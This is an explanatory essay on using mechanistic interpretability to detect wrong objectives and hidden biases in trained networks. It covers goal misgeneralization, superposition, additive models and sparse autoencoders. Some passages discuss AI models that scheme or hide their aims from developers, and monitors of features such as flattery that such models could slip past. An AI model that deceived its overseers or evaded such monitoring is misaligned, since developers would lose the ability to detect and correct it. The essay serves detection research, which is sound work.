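# Taking a trained neural network apart to find wrong objectives and hidden biases

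## What a model can learn other than what was intended

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, instead of on rules that a programmer wrote. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on examples and correcting it. People design the procedure and pick the examples, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms.

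A good score does not determine what a network has learned in training. A network can score well on every test its developers run while pursuing an objective they did not intend or relying on an accidental pattern in its training data. Partly for safety, some researchers propose to catch such problems by splitting the network into parts that people can understand and inspecting those parts. Others agree that a good score is not enough, but doubt that splitting the network is necessary or that it works well enough.

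### How training settles on one function

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is another adjustable number. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the layer before. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for one input. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

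Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a score, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that score, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves it. It repeats this many times. The quantity being improved is called the training objective. For a language model, this is mostly the probability the network assigned to the actual next word. For a game-playing agent, it is the total reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes this process as a search through possible weights for those that do well on an objective.

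This search compares candidates only by how they perform on the training examples. Let P be the distribution from which the examples come, and let f and g be the functions that two different settings of the weights compute. Suppose that

f(x) = g(x) for every x that P can produce, but f(x) ≠ g(x) for some x outside it.

If two functions, f and g, agree on every training example, they get the same training score, whatever the score measures and however many such examples the trainers collect. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and in training all the doors are red and nothing else is. Here f is "go to the door" and g is "go to the red thing". In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, f leads the agent to a door, while g can lead it to the furniture. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) bases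 its general account of such failures on the same idea. In that account, which function the network learns depends on which functions its design favors and on chance, for instance on the random starting weights.

Strict equality is an idealisation. In practice, developers see two networks with nearly the same average score, which can still disagree on individual inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this situation to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. The team took production-grade systems for images, medical scans, language and health records, and varied choices as trivial as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Scores on data like the training data stayed level, but performance on specially designed tests varied, and changing the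 seed alone could give a network a different shortcut. So large networks usually have many candidates like f and g, and which one training produces is partly luck.

### Three different faults

Suppose a company trains a help-desk assistant to raise the share of customers who do not write back within a week. The company wants the assistant to solve problems, but customers who give up do not write back either, so an assistant that wears people out with long forms will score very well. The network has learned the training objective, but that objective measures the wrong thing. Researchers call this goal misspecification, or a failure of outer alignment, a term Hubinger and colleagues use for a gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended.

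Suppose a scheduling assistant has a sound training objective: it earns a point whenever everyone on the list can attend the meeting. In every team it meets during training, the manager happens to be free only when everyone else is, so "find a time that suits everyone" and "find a time that suits the manager" earn the same points. Suppose training produces the version that suits the manager, and the company moves it to a hospital ward where a part-time nurse has the fullest diary. The assistant competently compares diaries and sends invitations, but the nurse misses every meeting. Its feedback was never wrong, yet its learned objective, meaning what its behaviour in fact aims at, differs from the training objective.

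This is usually called goal misgeneralization. To distinguish it from plain breakdown, Shah and colleagues require that the network still be capable of the intended task in the new setting and that its behaviour there fit some other goal. Experimenters have produced it in trained agents, first in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Researchers differ on what a learned objective is. For Shah and colleagues, a network has one if its behaviour can be viewed as solving some task, even without an inner representation of a goal or any "desire". Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with a narrower case, in which the network itself searches over possible outputs or plans and ranks them by an objective that it represents internally. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they call the problem of matching its objective to the training objective inner alignment.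 Their example of something that is not an optimizer is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. If a learned objective is only a good summary of behaviour, there may be no component inside the network that corresponds to it.

A network can predict the right thing and still have a hidden bias because of the sample it was trained on. Suppose a letting agency trains a network to predict from an application whether a tenant will pay on time. Its records include forty tenants from one district, most of whom paid late because the district's only large employer had closed that winter. The network learns to mark down every applicant from that district. Networks can also rely on cues other than places or groups of people. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks.

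There is no sharp line between a hidden bias and a misgeneralized goal, since both begin with a cue that happened to go along with success. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also compares the two. One difference is in what the data reward. On the agency's records, a network that ignores the district scores worse than one that uses it, so training pushes towards the bias. In the scheduling case, the two objectives score equally well. But biases can also arise when scores are equal, as the experiments with random seeds show. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can also have both a badly specified goal and bad generalization from that goal.

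Developers ordinarily check a trained network on a test set, which is a portion of the data that they set aside at random before training. This is a good guard against a network that has merely memorised its examples. D'Amour and colleagues treat it as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the same distribution. All three faults fall outside the contract:

- The help-desk test set counts customers who do not write back, so the exhausting assistant does as well on it as it did in training.
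- The scheduling test set contains only teams in which the manager's free slots suit everybody, and there the two objectives agree by construction.
- The letting agency's test set contains the same district and the same bad winter, so marking down the district raises the score.

If the letting agency trains several networks and keeps the one that scores best on its test set, it will tend to keep a biased one. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Toward Transparent AI* that test sets often encourage solutions that rely on dataset bias, as well as failing to reveal them.

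Other tests can tell f from g. D'Amour and colleagues use stress tests, which score subgroups separately, draw inputs from a deliberately different distribution, or compare pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. But someone has to choose the subgroup or the alteration beforehand, and perhaps nobody at the agency thought of the district.

### The parts of a network

Most current work concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

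h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how relevant the other available tokens are and adds a mixture of their information, weighted by that relevance. In "the keys to the cabinet are", attention can bring the plural of "keys" to the position where the network has to produce the verb. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's list of numbers by one set of weights, applies a function such as the ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second set. The values in the middle are the neurons that most of the debate is about. Both parts only add to the stream, so its final state is the sum of the input and every contribution, and one can ask what a given part contributed.

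The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons are points in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions, and a single neuron is the special case where the mixture contains only that neuron. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "this text is in French", and how far an activation extends along it gives the strength of the concept on that input. The term "feature" is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular.

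A circuit is a set of components and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. The idea owes much to *Zoom In* (2020), for which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of the image classifier InceptionV1. They traced, for instance, how the network recognises a car from its wheels and windows, and argued that people can read such algorithms from the weights.

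A component may become active on pictures of dogs without the network using it to recognise dogs. Researchers can test whether the network uses it by ablation, which means removing or weakening the component and watching how the output changes. Räuker and colleagues explain that if one neuron alone detects dogs, the classifier should get worse at recognising dogs without it. The result can mislead when several neurons detect dogs together, because the effect of removing one may depend on the context and on which others the researcher has removed.

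### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

Taking a network apart neuron by neuron is the obvious approach, but it is difficult because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found many neurons with a single clear meaning, such as detectors for curves at a particular angle, but they also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The images they generated to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, not some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Neurons of this kind are called polysemantic, and they quickly make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. The problem looked worse in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, cites an early count that averaged 3.6 identifiable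 patterns per neuron in a small language model. Studying larger units doesn't solve the problem, since single attention heads also mix meanings, according to Sharkey and colleagues, and whole layers are too coarse.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Even a single number can hold two features. For example, positive values could mean "in French" and negative values "mentions a dog". If both properties are rare, they seldom occur together and cancel out, so the sign usually shows which one is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the two features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

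Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31, so a readout for one feature also picks up roughly three tenths of its neighbour. This overlap is called interference, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of it if few features are active at once. Large layers can fit far more features this way, because a space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially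 with n.

Researchers have not settled how far this describes real models. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would carry over from their toy models. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, report "ample evidence" that networks encode features this way, while Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. Caution seems right, because neurons can respond to several features for other reasons. If two features each align with a different neuron in a two-neuron layer, rotating both by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the layer has room for them. Mixing also appears in networks with spare capacity. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

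Some of the apparent mixing of concepts in single neurons may be an artefact of how people measure it. A neuron active for both the "lender" and "riverside" meanings of "bank" may be responding to the shared word rather than compressing two concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) found that one word with different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning, in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Some researchers, including Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, think that many neurons are usable units after all.

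If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons' axes, a layer of 1,000 neurons holds at most 1,000 features, and a suitable change of axes would separate them. Under superposition, the layer holds more features than it has neurons, so any method that returns at most one direction per neuron must miss some of them.

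## The argument for taking a model apart

A list of parts does not tell anyone whether a network has a wrong objective or a hidden bias. Getting from the parts to that conclusion takes an argument with roughly five premises:

1. The network has parts that do separate jobs.
2. Some method can find those parts.
3. People, or other machines, can describe correctly what each part does.
4. Together, the descriptions account for the network's behaviour, including on inputs that nobody has tried.
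5. If the network has an unwanted aim or relies on an unwanted cue, the account shows it.

Sharkey and colleagues divide mechanistic interpretability into three steps: splitting a network into components, describing what the components do, and testing the descriptions. These steps cover the first four premises, but using the result to check a network for faults also requires the fifth.

Each premise can fail on its own. Suppose auditors examine the letting agency's network, which marks down every applicant from one district. If the network has no separable parts, every weight contributes a little to this penalty and a little to everything else, so the auditors can't isolate the penalty however they divide the network. If the network does have parts but the method fails to find them, the auditors end up studying mixtures of parts. This happens when someone studies a layer one neuron at a time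 but its features lie along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations, and parameter decomposition, which splits weights, are attempts to avoid this.

The auditors may also find the right component and describe it wrongly. Suppose it responds strongly to applications that mention unpaid rent and more weakly to the district's postcode. The auditors look only at the examples with the strongest response and label the component "arrears", which makes it look harmless and hides the postcode bias.

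A description that fits the inputs the auditors examined may fail on others. This matters because the purpose of taking a model apart is to learn what it will do on new inputs, since an intended and an unintended function can agree on all the old ones. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this problem about the company Goodfire's recent claim that single neurons are readable after all. The strength of that claim depends on which texts Goodfire used, and the post suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts, and sequences with a new pattern that the model has to pick up from the prompt. It also proposes testing whether an explanation tells you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

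Finally, people could miss the penalty even if the account were complete and correct. The account might run to millions of lines, or the penalty might come from many small effects that each look harmless.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

The argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a complete account of a network would show that it has no unwanted aim. In the weak version, researchers who take a network apart find some suspect parts, which they can then test, for instance by ablation.

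The strong version requires all five premises to hold for every part of the network and every input it might receive. The weak version requires only that a few parts separate cleanly enough to study, and a wrong description does limited harm because the test will often expose it. If the auditors suspect that a component penalises the district, they can remove it and see whether those applicants' scores rise, without understanding the rest of the network.

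One example is enough to show that a network has a fault, but showing that it has none requires accounting for everything it could do. An explanation of the network can be highly accurate on average and still miss a fault. If the network misbehaves on one input in 100,000, an explanation that leaves out the misbehaviour but is otherwise perfect still predicts 99.999% of the outputs correctly.

A search that finds nothing is still evidence, but how much depends on the quality of the search. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the network has an unwanted aim, and let s be the probability that the search would find such an aim if there were one. Assuming there are no false alarms, the probability after an empty search is

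p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and a search finds nothing, the probability of an unwanted aim falls to about 5.3% when the search catches half of all such aims, and to about 0.6% when it catches 95% of them. A confirmed finding shows that the network has an unwanted aim, even if the search was poor. Researchers can't determine s, the share of unwanted aims a search catches, from the search itself. They have to estimate it on networks whose faults they already know and hope that other faults are no harder to find.

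### A model that comes apart by design

Nearly all of the argument works for one kind of model, because its designers built it out of separate parts. The best-known example is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). It begins in the mid-1990s, when researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another method, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

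The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in the slides for *Transparent ML* that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might therefore send asthmatics home without the aggressive treatment that had helped them survive.

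The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix this problem, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they decided not to use the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers instead used logistic regression, which was less accurate but readable.

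Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features such as age, temperature and asthma. They fitted a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA²M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g turns p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The number β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. Training can give the curves and surfaces almost any shape, but the model can only add them up. The final version had 56 terms, 10 of which were for pairs.

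One can work out a prediction by hand. About a tenth of the patients died, which is log odds of roughly −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. If it adds exactly one and every other term is zero, the total is −1.2 and the probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%.

The asthma term again lowered the risk. But in this model a doctor can set the term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing any other term. Caruana and colleagues also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, two patterns the original project had missed, and they suspected the same cause. The model was readable and still predicted slightly better than the four others they compared it with, including logistic regression and random forests.

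The first four premises hold here by construction. The terms are separate because the formula only adds them up, and nobody has to search for them. A graph of a term shows exactly what the term does, and the sum of the terms gives the prediction for any patient. If the model uses asthma as a cue, at least one term that involves asthma is not flat.

Even so, the graph showed only that the model treated asthma as protective. It took medical knowledge to recognise this as dangerous, and some knowledge of how hospitals work to explain it. An exact description can also be too large or too messy to use. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmission, with more than 4,000 terms. Instead of going through them all, they took three patients and looked at the six terms that added most to each one's risk. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that common methods for fitting such models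 produce surfaces too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know.

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) introduced a neural version, which replaces each curve with a small neural network that receives a single input. Each network can be complicated inside, but it takes in one number and returns one number, so a graph of output against input captures it completely. When Agarwal and colleagues trained such a model to predict which defendants in Florida would reoffend, the curve for race showed a higher predicted risk for Black defendants than for white or Asian ones. Developers can remove that curve after training. Agarwal and colleagues advise against leaving race out from the start, because the bias is then likely to spread to inputs that correlate with race. So even a model with separate parts can spread a dependence over several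 of them, where no single curve would show it.

The price of the restriction is that inputs cannot interact. Let F be the sum of the terms for two yes-or-no inputs. Whatever shape the curves have,

F(0, 0) + F(1, 1) = F(0, 1) + F(1, 0)

because both sides contain the same four values and the same baseline twice. Now take two drugs that are harmless alone and dangerous together. Three of the four combinations should get a low score and the fourth a high one, which the equation forbids. On house prices in California, the additive networks of Agarwal and colleagues had a typical error of 0.562, against 0.492 for an unrestricted network, or about 14% more. On deaths in intensive care, they did practically as well as the unrestricted network.

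Adding terms for pairs of inputs recovers much of the lost accuracy. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a pairwise model on 300 spreadsheet-style datasets, and it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. They also made 40 harder tests by removing a connected region from the training data and testing on it. In these tests, their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading method based on decision trees. This is encouraging for anyone worried about new inputs, although it covers only one kind of shift between training and test data.

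Spreadsheets suit this treatment because each column usually means something by itself. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse where interactions among many inputs dominate. Language is presumably such a case, since what "not" or "bank" contributes to a sentence depends on the words around it. Researchers therefore have to discover parts of a transformer that nobody designed, and each premise becomes a claim about the network that could be false.

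### The case for understanding everything

Some researchers still want to understand trained networks completely. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The paper points out that even years after a large model is trained, its creators and users keep discovering things it can do, some of them harmful. If reverse engineering were possible, it might offer a more systematic way to explain such problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in future models.

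They began with tiny transformers, and in these, reading the weights did turn up faults. A model with one attention layer and no MLP works largely with triples of words: an earlier word a, the current word b and a possible next word c. The attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel. In each head, one set of weights determines how strongly b attends to a, and another determines which next words a makes more likely. Roughly, the head's effect has the form

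f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

so b and c never appear in the same factor. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently saw errors of this kind. Someone who only had the model's outputs might take "keep in bay" for a random slip, but the weights explain it, and they also predict which other slips to expect.

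"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes every part of its simplest attention model, leaving no algorithmic mystery. Whether this amounts to fully understanding the model depends, according to the paper, on what one means by understanding. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, just one of the resulting tables has some 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to keep in mind.

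Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, renewed the case for taking models apart in late 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, when others were turning to less ambitious work. Gao first compares interpretability to debugging. A programmer can look for a fault by adding print statements, which display chosen values while the program runs, but each experiment yields only a few bits of information, and together they can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the running program directly, and Gao says that programmers who switch to one suddenly notice many wrong assumptions they did not know they were making. Gao expects a mechanistic understanding of networks to help in the same way, especially where rival explanations predict the same outward behaviour. Gao's example is a model that is scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims from its developers.

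The second argument is that future systems will probably be very different from current ones. If developers get a model to behave well without knowing why their method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Gao likens this to repairing software by toggling vaguely relevant settings until it runs again. Developers who understand why their method works can better predict which changes would break it.

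Gao acknowledges that this is far off. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests of an explanation that researchers can think of, so they use weaker ones. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of room for measurable progress, and some has already been made. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team did this in new models that it had trained to have few connections, and Gao is so far only guessing that ordinary models could be explained as simply. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but thinks the benefits would justify the attempt.

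The comparison with a debugger supports the weak version of the argument better than the strong one. Programmers use debuggers to trace faults they have noticed or suspect, and nobody concludes that a program has no faults because a debugging session found none. Someone who replied to Gao's post makes a related point: answering even one question about a model perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, which they consider unattainable.

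Another argument for this ambition is that a developer who understood the cause of misbehaviour could correct it at its root. Simpler methods mostly find some signal of misbehaviour and then optimise against it, which favours models that obscure the signal. Correcting the cause seems to me too much to hope for from any method available now, but the argument is a reason someone might want more than a reliable way to detect misbehaviour.

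Anthropic's interpretability team, the largest programme of this kind, had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team's priorities "shifted substantially" over the previous year, towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Whether an objective has a location

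Asthma shows up in the pneumonia model because it has a term of its own. An objective may have nothing of the kind.

One researcher tried to isolate the objective of a small network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The plan was to train the network on one reward until it knew its environment well, and then to train it on a second, unrelated reward. If the network had little left to learn about the environment, the change in its weights during the second stage should mostly be a change of objective. Write W₁ for the weights after the first stage and W₂ for the weights after the second. The researcher subtracted the change from the earlier weights:

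W* = W₁ − (W₂ − W₁)

If the change contained the new objective, a network with the weights W* should avoid the second reward. Since the subtraction could damage the network's general abilities, the researcher briefly retrained it to restore them. The retrained network did not visibly avoid the second reward.

This is weak evidence that there was no objective to find. The second stage of training also changes how the network acts and what it represents about its environment, and these changes may hide any change to an objective. Reversing a change in the weights also may not reverse its effect on behaviour. But the plan also assumed that the network works out its actions from stored knowledge and a stored objective, which a trained network may not do. It might contain only a pointer, a disposition to pursue whatever some signal in the environment indicates, in which case part of the objective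 lies outside the network. Or it might have a collection of habits, each triggered by particular situations, which together look like the pursuit of a goal.

The scheduling assistant could suit the manager because it checks the manager's diary first, stops searching at the first slot that looks good enough, and gives little weight to people who rarely attend. None of these habits is objectionable by itself or is the aim of suiting the manager.

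One reply to this doubt is that the most dangerous networks might be the ones whose objective does have a location. To deceive its developers for long, a network would have to plan far ahead, which requires comparing possible plans by some standard. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the standard must be in one place or look the same in every situation.

If the assistant's aim is spread across its habits, a complete account of those habits would still predict that the nurse on the hospital ward misses every meeting. But someone would have to think to apply the account to her case, and anyone who thought of that could have tested the case on the assistant directly.

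## Splitting activations into features

To find more features in a layer than it has neurons, researchers usually train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the network under study. Two teams published detailed results on language models in the autumn of 2023, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. For the second paper, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic collected 8 billion activations from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and split them using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

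Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, in the extreme case by letting only one neuron be active at a time. The neurons still responded to more than one feature, because this can give a lower loss. Suppose a text contains one of four equally likely features, A to D, each followed by its own next word, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but can only give equal probability to the other three words when the neuron is off, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, so the team turned to splitting activations into features after training.

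### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ · x is the same kind of weighted sum that a neuron computes, and the ReLU lets the encoder leave most features off. The second half, the decoder, holds a direction dᵢ of length 1 for each feature and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

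x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Together, the directions make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to lower the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty. Researchers choose the number λ, which sets how much accuracy to trade for a lower total strength.

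The penalty is necessary because when a dictionary has more directions than the layer has dimensions, many combinations of directions can produce the same activation. For example, a layer with two neurons might have a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, for a total strength of 2.8. It is also twice the third direction, for a total strength of 2. Both reconstruct the activation without error, but the penalty is lower when only the third direction is used.

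This calculation does not depend on what the network does with the activation. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "red" and (0, 1) for "triangle", and later layers use the two separately. The penalty still favours a single "red triangle" direction if red triangles are common enough to justify a dictionary entry. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this defect feature composition and illustrates it with the same example.

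The penalty also makes strengths too small. If the autoencoder uses only the third direction, with strength f, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the strength is 1.9 instead of 2. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and use the top-k rule, which keeps the k strongest features for each activation. With k = 1, the autoencoder in the example would still use the third direction, but at its full strength of 2. A variant, BatchTopK, keeps the n × k strongest features across a batch of n activations, so that a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.

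Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful methods of finding sparse dictionaries, partly because these might recover features that the model itself cannot extract. They used a simple encoder instead, which is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one. An auditor looking for a rare aim would presumably need text that involves that aim. The method also assumes that models represent concepts as directions in their activations, but Sharkey and colleagues cite models that represent some concepts in other ways.

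### How features get their labels

An autoencoder returns numbered directions, and researchers must work out what each one represents. They usually start by collecting the texts that activate a feature most strongly and looking for what those texts share. For thousands of features, they have a language model do this and write a short description of each. Another model then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature responds to various texts, and its accuracy serves as a score. Anthropic reports that the features from 2023, which included ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew, scored higher than neurons on this test. A human judge who did not know which were features and which were neurons also rated the features higher.

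To learn what a feature does, and not only when it is active, researchers use steering. They raise the feature's strength while the model runs and watch the output. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, strengthening a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, made the model write base64, and strengthening one for Arabic script made it write Arabic.

Labels can be wrong even when the examples look clear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) could check some labels exactly, because they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers below 100 and could run all 10,000 sums. From examples in ordinary text, they had thought one feature stood for sums that end in 5, but it actually responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Every such sum ends in 5, so the examples fitted both labels, but the wrong label also covers sums such as 7 + 8.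 They made many mistakes of this kind, and they expected labels to be much worse for less clear-cut concepts, such as dozens of shades of refusal.

A feature's strongest examples also leave out its weaker responses, which is why the letting agency's auditors labelled a component "arrears" and missed the postcode. Ameisen and colleagues note that weak responses often mix several meanings. One feature they used to explain how a model recalls Michael Jordan's sport responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name.

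### Features that split and features with gaps

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary, one base64 feature became three, each with a narrower meaning. Anthropic at first described the size of the dictionary as a "knob" for choosing how finely to view a model. Researchers now often count this feature splitting as a defect, though Sharkey and colleagues note that some dispute it. Splitting can leave the dictionary without a feature for the general concept. A feature for punctuation may break up into features for commas, full stops and question marks, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the model may use the general concept of punctuation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

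Feature absorption is more dangerous for anyone who relies on labels, because a general feature remains but is inactive on some inputs that fit its label. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), for example, a feature for words starting with S is not active on the word "short". This happens because the sparsity penalty adds up the strengths of the active features. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular, and suppose that the activation on "short" is p + c. Representing it with both features gives a penalty of 2, while a single feature in the direction (p + c)/√2 gives a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if the "short" feature includes the S direction and the general feature is inactive on that word.

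Suppose an auditor monitors a feature labelled "flattery", and the dictionary also has a feature for flattery directed at doctors. The general feature may be inactive when the model flatters a doctor, and the examples that activate it most strongly would give the auditor no reason to suspect this.

More training is unlikely to fix splitting and absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that learning a general feature alongside a specific one that occurs only with it is almost never a stable solution under a sparsity penalty, whereas splitting and absorption are. If so, they are part of the optimal solution, and researchers have to change the training objective to avoid them. *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to penalties computed separately for each input, and adds a term that rewards consistent use of features across inputs. It reports significantly less splitting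 and absorption with no loss in reconstruction quality. Other methods, such as *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy of general and specific features into the dictionary.

### Tracing a computation from feature to feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) shows which features are present at a layer, but not how the model computed them. To study the computation, researchers use a transcoder, which has an encoder, a dictionary and a sparsity penalty like an SAE, but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder feature therefore represents a small step of computation, which detects one direction in the MLP's input and adds another to its output.

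Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. E(ℓ) holds the encoder weights, and D(k→ℓ) holds the directions that features of layer k write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimizes the squared prediction error, summed over layers, plus a penalty that levels off as a feature gets stronger. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token.

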